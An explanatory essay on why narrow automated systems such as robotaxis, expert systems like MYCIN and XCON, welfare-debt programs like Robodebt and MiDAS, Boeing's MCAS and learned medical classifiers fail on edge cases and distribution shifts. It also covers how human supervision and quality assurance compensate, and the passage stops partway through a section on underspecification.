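# Why narrow automated systems fail on edge cases, and the case for human quality assurance and supervision

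## What are narrow automation, edge cases and human oversight?

A narrow automated system is a machine or program that does one bounded task, such as driving a taxi, picking parcels out of a bin or reading X-rays. It may follow rules engineers wrote, patterns it learned from data, or both. These systems often do well in ordinary conditions but fail abruptly in unusual ones, which engineers call edge cases. The usual remedy is to keep people on hand to check the work or step in.

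In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, an essay on robotaxis (self-driving taxis), Koopman describes two scenes in which an ordinary stop sign can cause trouble. In the first, the sign is on a fixed pole and a pedestrian is resting a hand on it. The car should stop, wait for the pedestrian to let go and cross, if they mean to, and then drive on. In the second, a road worker is holding the sign on a loose pole, and the car should stop and wait until the worker flips the sign to "slow".

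Both scenes contain a person, a pole and a stop sign, all of which are common in any decent set of training data. The important difference is whether the pole is fixed in the ground. Other clues are unreliable. The worker is probably wearing high-visibility clothing, and a construction zone may be in view, though it could be round a corner. A detailed map may list the permanent signs, but maps contain mistakes and some vehicles don't carry one.

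### Rules, learning and brittleness

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2025* (2025), an Australian government page, describes general-purpose AI as systems that can do many different tasks, like writing, coding or translating. Narrow systems differ in the range of tasks they do, so a robotaxi may contain a large, flexible model and still be narrow because it only drives.

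In rule-based automation, an engineer decides in advance what the machine will do in each condition. A warehouse cart, for example, halts when its bumper touches something. In learned automation, a program extracts statistical patterns from examples, as when camera software learns to recognize pedestrians from many labelled pictures. Most robots of any complexity combine the two. Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, gives the example of a tiger in the road. Learned software labels the object, and a written rule then makes the car stop for any animal in its path. If the software misses the tiger, even a well-written rule won't be triggered.

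Brittleness is a sharp loss of performance when conditions move outside those that a system's makers built or trained it for. Cummings gives examples from both learned perception and hand-written rules. When snow partly covers the lane markings or a branch hides part of a traffic sign, perception software can fail to recognise what any driver would. Her example of a

 failure in written rules is a driverless shuttle that came up behind a tractor-trailer. The truck's driver backed up very slowly to get more room, expecting the vehicle behind to back up too, as a human driver would have done. The shuttle had no rule for this and could not drive in reverse, and the two collided. Perception software has changed a good deal since Cummings wrote in 2021, so some of the failures she lists may have gone away, but better cameras would not have fixed the shuttle's missing rule or its inability to reverse.

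### Distributions, heavy tails and limits of use

A distribution here is the mix of cases that a system is trained on or encounters in use, including how often each occurs. A distribution shift occurs when the mix in use differs from the mix in training. For example, rain causes a distribution shift for a car trained only on data from sunny days, because it changes both what the cameras record and how the car handles. A single input unlike the training data is called an out-of-distribution input.

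Such an input can be ordinary. Koopman imagines training data in two clusters, dry roads and wet roads. A frozen or flooded road lies far outside both, so the software has no basis for a response. But a damp road with no puddles lies between the clusters, and the software might arbitrarily treat it as fully dry or fully wet.

Some distributions have a heavy tail, which means that many kinds of event are each rare but together common enough to matter. Koopman's list of things a street robot might encounter includes chairs that residents put out to hold parking spaces, road closures for foot races, Halloween, and students sprinting from the bus across a busy road because class is about to start. Each accounts for little driving. He has argued since at least *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that surprises on the road follow this pattern, so a cycle of driving, failing and fixing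 may never fix them all.

One way to cope with edge cases is to restrict the conditions in which a machine operates. Its operational design domain is the stated set of conditions (places, weather, speeds, tasks) in which its makers intend it to work. Standardland's *ODD*, an entry in an online glossary of standards terms, gives the example of a vehicle that operates only within a defined area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. According to NIST, the US standards institute, industry and government now broadly accept the operational design domain as the way for manufacturers to state what a vehicle's automation is designed for.

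A well-defined operating domain excludes whole classes of difficult conditions, such as snow or night driving. It is much less effective against edge cases inside the domain, since a road worker can hold up a stop sign in daylight, in the middle of the mapped area, when the car is moving slowly.

### What counts as an edge case

Koopman's examples fall into three kinds, and they call for different remedies.

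The simplest kind of edge case is a novel object. Ed Olson, chief executive of the autonomous-vehicle company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew (2026) the example of someone walking down the street with a disco ball. Koopman's example is a stop sign telling drivers to yield to crossing jet fighters, which he has seen at naval air stations. Sometimes the object is familiar and only one of its attributes is new. Koopman's team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data didn't include rain or construction zones, where people wear yellow.

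Other edge cases are novel combinations of ordinary objects, like the stop sign on the loose pole. These are harder to collect because a list of objects won't reveal them. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ExceptionDrive*, make the same point about other vehicles. A car must stop for a vehicle that blocks its lane, but it may need to yield to the same vehicle in an intersection, or drive round it if there is enough room. They therefore sorted hazards into 21 tasks by what the car has to do about them, and edited such hazards into real street images from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. Seven research planners (programs that choose a car's path) then planned a route through each of 3,181 altered scenes. The best entered the hazard zone in 78% of scenes and the worst in 92%.

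These results are bad, but they are not crash rates. The planners were research software, the test scored one planned path per scene without letting the planner correct it as the hazard came closer, and the edited images may themselves be unlike anything in the training data. The results do show that good scores on routine benchmark scenes are poor evidence of how a planner will handle scenes like these.

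The remaining kind is a rare event that belongs to the normal distribution but is missing from the data only because the sample was too small. Koopman compares it to learning the odds of the Powerball lottery from a million purchased tickets. Each ticket has a 1 in 292,201,338 chance of winning a grand prize, so a sample of that size has roughly one chance in 300 of containing even one winner, and a program trained on it would probably treat grand prizes as impossible. A driving equivalent might be a dry road that is slippery because someone spilled oil or sand on it. The distribution hasn't shifted and the engineers collected their data properly, so the gap is hard to see. A set of dry-road recordings with no oil spills looks complete, even to someone who would notice that sunny-day recordings lack rain.

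Koopman defines edge cases as things "under-represented (or entirely missing) in the training data". He rejects the everyday meaning of something odd, which companies sometimes use to suggest that an embarrassing failure was a freak event. In his conference slides, *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, Koopman (2026) calls what a person finds rare or extreme "irrelevant". A construction vest is an edge case for a car whose training drives all avoided construction zones. Whether something is an edge case therefore depends on how well someone prepared the system for it, and two robots on the same street can have different edge cases.

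Not everyone uses the term this way, and Koopman himself didn't always. *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) and the blog excerpts published alongside it defined an edge case as a rare situation that needs specific design attention. They used "corner case" for a combination of normal conditions, such as an icy road, low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. Yet they already allowed that a case might look unremarkable to a person, such as a light haze that makes perception fail. The glossary from BSI, the British standards body, departs further from this usage. Its *Edge case* (2022) covers only a single rare but plausible value within a scenario, and its *Corner case* (2020) covers only a rare but plausible combination of values. By BSI's definitions, the road worker's stop sign is arguably neither, since road works are not rare.

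A more exact version of Koopman's idea comes from Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*. (They say "corner case" for what Koopman calls an edge case.) Let $x$ be a sensor reading, $y$ its correct label, and $P_D$ the distribution of the training data. The pair is a corner case if and only if

$$P_D(x, y) \approx 0.$$

Schmidt and colleagues show why a list of unusual scenes can't define edge cases. One published taxonomy counts a traffic jam as an anomaly. But BMW and Daimler have systems that drive the car only in traffic jams, with a person ready to take over, and for those systems an open road would be unusual.

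Koopman's version is circular. He holds that, equipment defects aside, a self-driving car that makes a mistake "has by definition encountered an edge case". If so, the claim that automated systems fail on edge cases can't be false, and it explains nothing. The formula avoids this problem because it refers only to the data, so one could in principle find the corner cases first and then count the failures. However, a system may generalise well enough to handle something absent from its data. It may also fail on something present there, such as a child running out from behind a parked car, which is a known danger but still hard to handle.

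The two versions also differ on when a case stops being an edge case. Under the formula, it stops as soon as examples of it enter the training set. Koopman, Kane and Black similarly say that a case is no longer an edge case once engineers have identified and handled it. But Koopman now warns that retraining on a known problem sometimes doesn't work, so the car can still get a case wrong after examples of it are in the data.

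For machines that combine written rules with learned parts, the sensible definition of an edge case is a situation that the rules do not provide for or that the training data under-represent, however common it is in the world. The shuttle and the reversing truck fit this definition, as does the damp road. Whether failures cluster in such situations still has to be checked.

### What people do

People can make up for these gaps in several roles, which can be told apart by who has to notice the problem.

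A continuous supervisor watches the whole time a system is running, so the system doesn't have to detect problems itself. One example is the test driver in *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a January 2026 draft of rules from the California Department of Motor Vehicles. The test driver sits in the driver's seat, monitors the road and the car, and can take over at once.

A person who helps only on request does not watch the machine continuously, so its software has to detect that something is wrong and send for help. The draft calls this person a remote assistant. From another location, the assistant gives the vehicle information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage, or tells it to reach a minimal risk condition, a safe state such as a stop at the roadside. A typical question is whether a traffic light is red. The draft distinguishes remote assistants from remote drivers, who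 steer and brake in real time.

An output checker reviews what the system has produced, before or after it takes effect. The checker might be a clinician who rereads a scan after the software has analyzed it, or an engineer who reviews recordings of a robotaxi's near misses. Checkers can catch errors the software gave no sign of, but only in the outputs someone chooses to review.

Whoever sets the limits of use has to anticipate problems before the system is deployed. This is usually the manufacturer, which defines those limits as the operational design domain, but regulators set limits too. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules adopted in April 2026 that let the department restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds and weather conditions when public safety requires it. Local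 emergency officials can also close an area to driverless cars during an incident.

Koopman's slides divide the work into more roles. Besides operating and supervising, he lists voting in one of the system's decisions, judging whether a vehicle may move after a collision, standing by unimpaired, and maintenance. He argues that people in all these roles have a safety responsibility. He says the companies disagree, at least about remote assistants, whose contribution they present as optional advice. He replies, plausibly, that anyone who affects what the car does is involved in its safety.

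Human supervision means a person watching or on call while the system runs, able to correct or stop it. Human quality assurance means people checking its outputs and reporting errors to whoever can fix them. Koopman asks for both whenever a car meets an edge case, and calls them an operational response and an engineering feedback response. If a remote assistant tells a car that the worker's sign still reads "stop", that trip goes safely, but the next car to arrive has the same problem. An engineer can collect a thousand such scenes and retrain the software, which may help later cars but comes too late for anyone in the first. One employee can do both jobs, as when a test driver grabs the wheel and then files a report.

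Supervision and quality assurance also fail in different ways. Supervision works only if a person is paying attention or the machine requests help in time, and the person then responds correctly. Koopman points out that if a human assistant mistakes a red light for a green one, the car cannot be expected to catch the mistake before it accelerates. Quality assurance can be done more slowly, but it depends on someone finding the error and on the repair working. If the distribution of edge cases has a heavy enough tail, even many successful repairs may leave the overall risk about the same.

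Koopman expects people to be necessary for a long time. He thinks that catching enough edge cases to make robotaxis acceptably safe is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all, and that outside tightly constrained conditions the service is not viable now without remote assistants. This is one experienced engineer's judgement, not a measurement. It also leaves open whether the assistants are good enough, and whether a company can manage with few enough of them to make money. Similar questions arise for a warehouse robot or a program that reads scans, including how far people make up for the machine's brittleness, what that costs, and how long they will have to do it.

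## Why do rule-based systems fail on cases their authors did not foresee?

The driverless shuttle that met a reversing truck had no rule for what was happening. Rule-based systems also fail when a rule applies where it shouldn't. Suppose a warehouse cart has the rule "if the cart has a load and the dock door is open, drive forward into the trailer". The rule's author assumed a dock door would be open only when a trailer was behind it. One day a truck driver pulls away early and leaves the door open, so the loaded cart follows its rule and drives off the edge of the dock.

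### How a rule fires

Rule-based programs usually follow a design called a production system, which McCarthy (1984) describes in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*. Each rule has a pattern and an action. The program compares the pattern with the facts currently in its database. If they match, it carries out the action, and if they don't, it tries another rule.

The cart's sensors reduce the loading dock to two facts, that there is a load and that the door is open. Both facts match the rule's conditions, so the program turns the wheels. The missing trailer has no effect because the database doesn't record trailers. No later step compares the outcome with what the rule's author wanted. An engineer could add a rule that does this, such as "stop if the floor ahead disappears", but that rule would have its own short list of conditions and unstated assumptions.

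McCarthy's main example was MYCIN, a 1970s program for advising doctors on treating meningitis and bacterial blood infections. Doctors answered questions about symptoms, laboratory results and suspected bacteria, and MYCIN then recommended antibiotics. McCarthy reports that, within its field, it scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as specialists in bacterial disease when the specialists had to work in the same way.

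If a doctor told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, it recommended two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die first, because cholera kills through diarrhoea and fluid loss, which need immediate treatment. MYCIN had variables for bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but none for illness or death, so its rules could not account for the patient dying before the treatment was finished.

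McCarthy called such programs "brittle" because they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually don't recognise their own limits. The cholera advice illustrates the second problem. MYCIN did much better with Legionnaires' disease, which doctors came to understand only after the program was finished. When a doctor typed in the new bacterium, MYCIN replied "unrecognized response". This didn't help the doctor, but it was safer than a confident prescription because the doctor then knew to look elsewhere.

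McCarthy expected a physician to notice that the cholera advice was incomplete, and he thought MYCIN did reasonably well as long as its user had common sense and understood what the program left out. In an earlier draft, *What is common sense and what programs need it*, McCarthy (1983) argued more generally that until programs have some common sense, a person has to judge whether a program is usable in a given situation. This is an early argument for human supervision, and it demands a lot of the supervisor, because the doctor has to know enough medicine to see what correct advice leaves out.

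### The qualification problem

The obvious repair for the cart is to add a condition, so that it drives forward only if a trailer is there. But the trailer might be full, or its floor might be rotten. The driver might have left the brakes off, so that the trailer rolls away as the cart's front wheels touch it. Someone might be asleep inside. AI researchers call this the qualification problem: nobody can list all the exceptions to a rule about the everyday world. If $L$ means that the cart has a load, $D$ that the door is open, $F$ that the cart should drive forward, and each $E$ is an exception, the full rule would be

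$$L \land D \land \neg E_1 \land \neg E_2 \land \neg E_3 \land \dots \Rightarrow F$$

and the dots never end. Even if they did, the cart would have to check every exception before each trip, and it has no sensor for most of them.

People avoid this problem by assuming that things are normal until something suggests otherwise. A program can imitate them by replacing the whole list with a single condition, "nothing is abnormal here", which it treats as true unless it has evidence against it. Logicians call such reasoning nonmonotonic because a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion, which cannot happen in ordinary logic. The single condition shortens the rule, but it doesn't tell the program what counts as abnormal, and the program still misses any abnormality that no sensor records. McCarthy writes in *Concepts of Logical AI* that in most AI formalisms, a person decides which phenomena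 to take into account before constructing the theory. A machine with human-level ability would have to decide for itself what is relevant.

Some critics think that more rules could never have been enough. *The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, a column in Communications of the ACM, recounts the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's argument that human experts don't work by following rules. Even when they can state their rules, they can't explain how they know that a rule is relevant to a given case. His opponents believed the programs just needed more rules and facts. The column sides with Dreyfus and claims that no expert system (a program meant to capture a specialist's knowledge) ever reached expert level. MYCIN's scores appear to contradict that claim. The most likely explanation is that the comparison made the specialists work in MYCIN's format, where someone had already decided which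 facts were relevant. If so, MYCIN matched them at applying rules, but the test left out the skill Dreyfus had in mind, which is judging what is relevant.

### When exceptions collide

Each exception an engineer adds can also conflict with the others. Suppose the cart's engineers add two sensible ones. The cart must stop where it is if a person is inside the trailer, and it must move clear of the doorway if the fire alarm sounds. If the alarm sounds while a worker is in the trailer and the cart is in the doorway, stopping blocks the worker's way out, and driving clear moves a heavy machine next to someone who is running.

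*Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* (Yen, Juang and MacGregor, 1991) describes several standard ways to break such ties in rule-based systems. Its experimental system, CLASP, normally follows any preference an engineer has stated explicitly. If there is none, it chooses the more specific instruction. One instruction is more specific than another if the other applies in every case where it does, so "stop for a person carrying a ladder" beats "stop for a person". This works well when an exception falls entirely within a general rule. But neither of the two dock exceptions is more specific than the other, because alarms sound without anyone in the trailer and people enter trailers without an alarm. Without a stated preference, CLASP would then choose whichever instruction an engineer defined most recently, regardless of the worker's safety.

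The engineers can settle this conflict with a third rule, but only if they foresee it. Twenty exceptions form 190 pairs and over a million possible combinations. Most are harmless or never occur, but someone still has to work out which ones cause problems.

The best-documented case of this burden is XCON, a program that the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure its machines. Digital let customers choose from a very large set of components, and XCON worked out a complete system from each order. Middlesex University's lecture notes, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, credit it with 80,000 orders by 1986, an accuracy of 95 to 98 per cent and savings of about $25 million a year. The notes also report that an earlier attempt to write a conventional program for the job had failed.

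XCON was hard to keep correct. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that after seven years it had 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. Wright (1993) gives Digital's own estimate that 40 to 50 per cent of the product knowledge changed each year. Soloway and colleagues found XCON's performance satisfactory but the program increasingly difficult to change, and Digital developed a new rule language, RIME, for its successor. Engineers can't safely change a rule without knowing what it is for, and Yen and colleagues, who call the upkeep a "nightmare", trace much of it to rules whose purpose nobody had clearly specified.

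XCON had an easier job than a robotaxi. It dealt only with parts that Digital itself made, so the company could in principle know about every new component before the first customer ordered one, while a robotaxi company gets no advance notice of what will be on the road. Even so, a large share of XCON's rules went out of date each year.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme applied one simple rule to hundreds of thousands of people. The country's welfare law sets benefits by what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office held employers' figures for longer periods, often a whole financial year. According to the royal commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the system compared the employer's figure with what the person had declared and asked the person to explain any difference online. If the person didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference, or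 logged on and truthfully confirmed their total for the year, the system divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights. It raised a debt wherever the averaged income was too high for the benefit paid.

A simplified example shows what goes wrong. Suppose the benefit is \$500 a fortnight, a recipient may earn \$100 a fortnight without losing any of it, and each further dollar of earnings reduces it by 50 cents. (These rates are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.) A woman works full time for the first 13 fortnights of the year at \$2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing. She then leaves to study, earns nothing, and correctly receives the full \$500 for the remaining 13. Her annual earnings are \$26,000, and spread over 26 fortnights they come to

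$$\frac{13 \times 2000 + 13 \times 0}{26} = 1000 \text{ dollars a fortnight.}$$

| Per fortnight | Working (1–13) | Studying (14–26) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | \$2,000 | \$0 |
| Averaged earnings | \$1,000 | \$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | none claimed | \$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | none claimed | \$50 |
| Apparent overpayment | \$0 | \$450 |

Based on the averaged figure, her benefit should have fallen by \$450, half of \$900, in each fortnight of study. Over 13 fortnights, this makes a debt of \$5,850. The scheme could add a 10 per cent penalty, bringing the demand to \$6,435, even though she owes nothing. Had her employer reported the exact dates she worked, the system would have averaged her pay over only the 13 fortnights she worked and found no debt.

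This is close to what happened to Deanna Amato, who had worked full time for half a financial year and then claimed a student allowance. Her court case forced the government to concede that the method was unlawful.

The rule was right only for people whose income stayed the same all year, and hardly any recipients had such an income. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the commission, gives figures for recipients who had earnings. Income was stable across the year for fewer than 3 per cent of those on youth payments, around 5 per cent of those on the main unemployment benefit, and between 5 and 10 per cent of those on parenting payments. The rule made no provision for irregular earnings, although they were normal among the people it applied to.

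For years before Robodebt, the department compared tax and welfare records and sometimes averaged incomes, often with the recipient's agreement. But it treated a mismatch as a reason for a compliance officer to look at the file, speak to the recipient and, if necessary, ask the employer for details. Officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. Under Robodebt the department largely removed the officers, and from September 2016 it sent about 20,000 letters a week, although its pilots had shown that only about 40 per cent of people made contact. By late January 2017, according to an overview in the Tasmanian Times, 99,404 recipients had debts based on averaging, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

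The government eventually refunded \$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling \$1.751 billion. These sums probably include some money that people did owe, but the averaging couldn't show who owed it or how much. The government had expected the budget package containing Robodebt to save \$1.7 billion over five years. *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP* quotes the commission's estimate that the scheme instead cost the Commonwealth \$971 million.

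Some of this was foreseen. Lawyers inside the social services department warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and a policy adviser there warned that the resulting debts might be wrong. Later, members of an appeals tribunal set aside individual debts because an average does not prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal was doing quality assurance and found the error, but nobody changed the rule in response. Some of the blame lies with particular people. *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026) reports that two of the six people whom the royal commission referred to the National Anti-Corruption Commission had engaged in serious corrupt conduct.

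### MiDAS and the value of a human check

Robodebt doesn't show how much difference the missing officers would have made, because there is no matched group of cases that officers handled. Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS to find benefit fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. MiDAS decided some cases automatically and passed others to staff, which allows a rough comparison.

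The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that the claimants had not appealed. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reports that the agency reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 findings the program had made alone, and 44 per cent of the 22,589 that the program had started and an investigator had then handled. A better-known figure is 93 per cent, which the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) still gives as the system's error rate. That figure comes from an earlier stage, when the state had looked at only some of the cases (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016).

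The gap between 85 and 44 per cent suggests that the investigators helped, but the agency did not assign cases to people at random, and the cases it sent to investigators may have been stronger. A reversal also doesn't always mean that the claimant was entitled to the money. The agency says that in most reversals, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not meant to defraud anyone. A mismatch between two wage records can reveal an overpayment, but it is weak evidence of the dishonesty that a legal finding of fraud requires. Northern Express (2025) describes a claimant whose employer paid her every two weeks. She halved each payment to report a weekly income, while her employer reported what she had earned each week. Because the figures didn't match, MiDAS classified her case as fraud, and she needed a year and a half to clear her name.

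A 44 per cent reversal rate is still very bad for cases that a person had handled. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim release *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the main reason. By then the agency had reviewed 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement and reversed 6,872. In 72 per cent of those reversals, the original finding rested on wages averaged over a quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed. This was Robodebt's mistake with a shorter period, and findings based on it make up about a third of the reviewed cases. (The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, so some of the original findings may have been correct.) Investigators who rely on the same averaged wages as the program will reach the same wrong answer. A human check catches a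 bad rule only if the checker can look at evidence the rule ignores and is free to disagree with it.

### MCAS

Rules that control physical machines can fail in the same way. Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Its rule, in outline, was to move the tail surface to push the nose down if the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was too high.

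The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them at a time. Its rules relied on that sensor working but did not list this as a condition. On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, the sensor read about 21 degrees too high. Every listed condition appeared to hold, so MCAS pushed the nose down. Each time the pilots corrected this, MCAS pushed the nose down again, more than 20 times in all. All 189 people on board died. Five months later, a false reading activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 more people died.

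Boeing had considered that MCAS might act when it shouldn't, and its safety analysis relied on the pilots to deal with it. According to the final report of the US House transportation committee in 2020, Boeing assumed that pilots would react within four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the unwanted tail movement but not the sensor fault behind it. In the real flights, the faulty sensor also set off several other warnings, which the crews had to interpret while the nose was dropping. Boeing's redesign added a check that the original rule lacked, comparing both sensors and disabling MCAS if they disagree.

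### Where rules work well

Rules can still be a good choice, mainly because people can read them. A person can work through the example above by hand and find the line that caused the false debt, which is rarely possible with a learned system. MYCIN could show a doctor the reasoning behind its advice, and the doctor could then decide whether to accept it. But people can only read rules they have access to, and Robodebt's debt notices did not explain the calculation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore recommended that the government publish the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them. It also recommended giving the people affected a clear way to seek review.

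Rules are also reliable where someone can make their hidden assumptions true. A welding robot in a car factory typically works inside a fence, where a clamp holds every part in the same position and opening the gate cuts the power to the arm. The engineers need no rule for a visitor who leans in or a forklift that takes a short cut, because neither can reach the arm while it is moving. They have dealt with the qualification problem by changing the robot's surroundings instead of adding rules.

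The fence around the robot arm takes up floor space, and the clamps fit only the parts they were made for. When a bent part arrives, operators usually stop the robot and send someone in. On an open warehouse floor, the same arm would need to recognise people, pallets and loose packaging from any angle and in any light. Nobody has managed to write adequate rules for that, so engineers turned to systems that learn from examples.

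## Why do learned systems fail outside their training data?

When engineers fit a formula to labelled pictures so that a warehouse arm will stop for people, they don't have to describe what a person looks like. But neither they nor the training procedure specifies what the formula should do with a picture unlike any they collected.

### What training promises

The formula is usually a neural network, which contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers, written together as $\theta$. For each training example, with input $x_i$ and correct answer $y_i$, a loss function $\ell$ measures how wrong the network's answer $f_\theta(x_i)$ is. Training adjusts the numbers to make the average loss over all $n$ examples small:

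$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

Engineers then check the network on a test set, which contains examples from the same source as the training data that were kept out of training. The test error is a good estimate of the error in use if the test examples are drawn at random from the cases the system will meet and the mix of cases stays the same. Both conditions are hard to meet on a street. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that street scenes vary in so many ways that even an approximately random sample is very difficult to collect.

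Even a perfect random sample only supports a claim about a network's average loss. A picture outside the sample doesn't affect the measured loss, so two networks that agree on every sampled picture get the same score even if they disagree on every other picture. Networks often handle unfamiliar pictures correctly, but a low average loss doesn't guarantee that they will.

The average also hides groups of cases. If group $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of the cases in use, and the system gets a fraction $e_g$ of that group wrong, its overall error is

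$$E = \sum_g p_g\, e_g.$$

Suppose that people carrying large boxes make up 0.1 per cent of the cases a warehouse camera records, and that the software gets 40 per cent of these wrong and 1 per cent of everything else. Then

$$E = 0.001 \times 0.40 + 0.999 \times 0.01 \approx 0.0104,$$

or 1.04 per cent. An engineer who looked only at the total would hardly notice the problem.

Training lowers a sum of the same kind, so it puts little weight on the rare group. Eliminating every error on the box carriers would lower the average error by 0.04 percentage points, less than the 0.05 points gained by cutting the error on everything else from 1 to 0.95 per cent. A random sample of 1,000 pictures also has more than a one in three chance of containing no box carriers. Abrecht and colleagues note that standard training counts every example equally, although some mistakes do far more harm than others.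 Engineers can give the dangerous cases more weight or include more of them, but only if they have anticipated the danger.

### When the mix changes

Suppose the warehouse starts selling furniture, and people with large boxes grow to 10 per cent of cases. The overall error becomes $0.1 \times 0.40 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.049$, or 4.9 per cent. This is nearly five times the old figure, although the software and its error within each group have not changed. Such a change in the mix of cases is the simplest form of distribution shift.

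The errors within a group can change too. A camera's sensor ages, which alters every picture it takes. Electric scooters appeared on streets after many datasets were complete. Abrecht and colleagues expect a detector trained on those datasets to label a scooter rider as a pedestrian, even though the rider moves much faster. Engineers can't predict the error on scooters by reweighting old test results, because the old tests contain no scooters.

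Hospitals ran into distribution shift early. Epic, a large US supplier of medical records software, offered hospitals a model that scored patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had developed it on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, compared its scores with the records of 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, 7 per cent of which involved sepsis. They measured the AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but they found 0.63. At a typical alert threshold, the model raised alerts in 18 per cent of stays, only about one in eight of which involved sepsis,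 and missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis.

Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. Different patients are probably not the whole explanation, since Epic and the Michigan team also defined sepsis differently. At the same hospital system, Kamran and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* that the model's AUC was 0.87 when they counted scores from the whole stay, but 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 when they used only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. The model had apparently picked up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. Epic had rebuilt the model by 2022, according to the health news site STAT, changing its definition of when sepsis begins and advising hospitals to train it on their own records first.

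### Shortcuts

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. For example, a doctor's suspicion of sepsis helps identify cases in old records, but it can't give that doctor an early warning.

Geirhos and colleagues' simplest demonstration used pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network correctly classified new pictures with the same arrangement. But when the researchers moved the shapes, the network classified a star in a moon's corner as a moon, because it had learned to use position. Shape and position had both predicted the right answer perfectly in training, so nothing in the data favored shape.

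*Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (Zech et al., 2018) describes a medical example of this. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. About 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent of the NIH images. A neural network could tell which of these two places an image came from more than 99.9 per cent of the time, so it could use the hospital as a clue to the disease.

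A network trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Pneumonia was more common at one of the two hospitals, so sorting the images by hospital alone would have scored 0.861 on the first test. To test whether the unequal rates caused the gap, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in those rates. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on new images from the original hospitals. When one hospital's rate was ten times the other's, the network's score rose on images from those hospitals but not on images from Indiana.

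Zech and colleagues found no significant drop in performance in two of their five main comparisons between hospitals. Later work suggests that such drops are common in radiology but often small. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 algorithms with results from both inside and outside the original hospitals. About 81 per cent did at least slightly worse outside, but only 24 per cent lost 0.10 or more on a scale from 0 to 1.

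### Equal scores, different behaviour

A network sometimes learns a shortcut because it lowers the training loss more than the intended rule would. In other cases both fit the training data equally well, and which one the network learns depends on chance. Training usually starts from random numbers and takes the examples in random order, so running the same procedure twice produces two different networks. D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the test set but behave differently in use.

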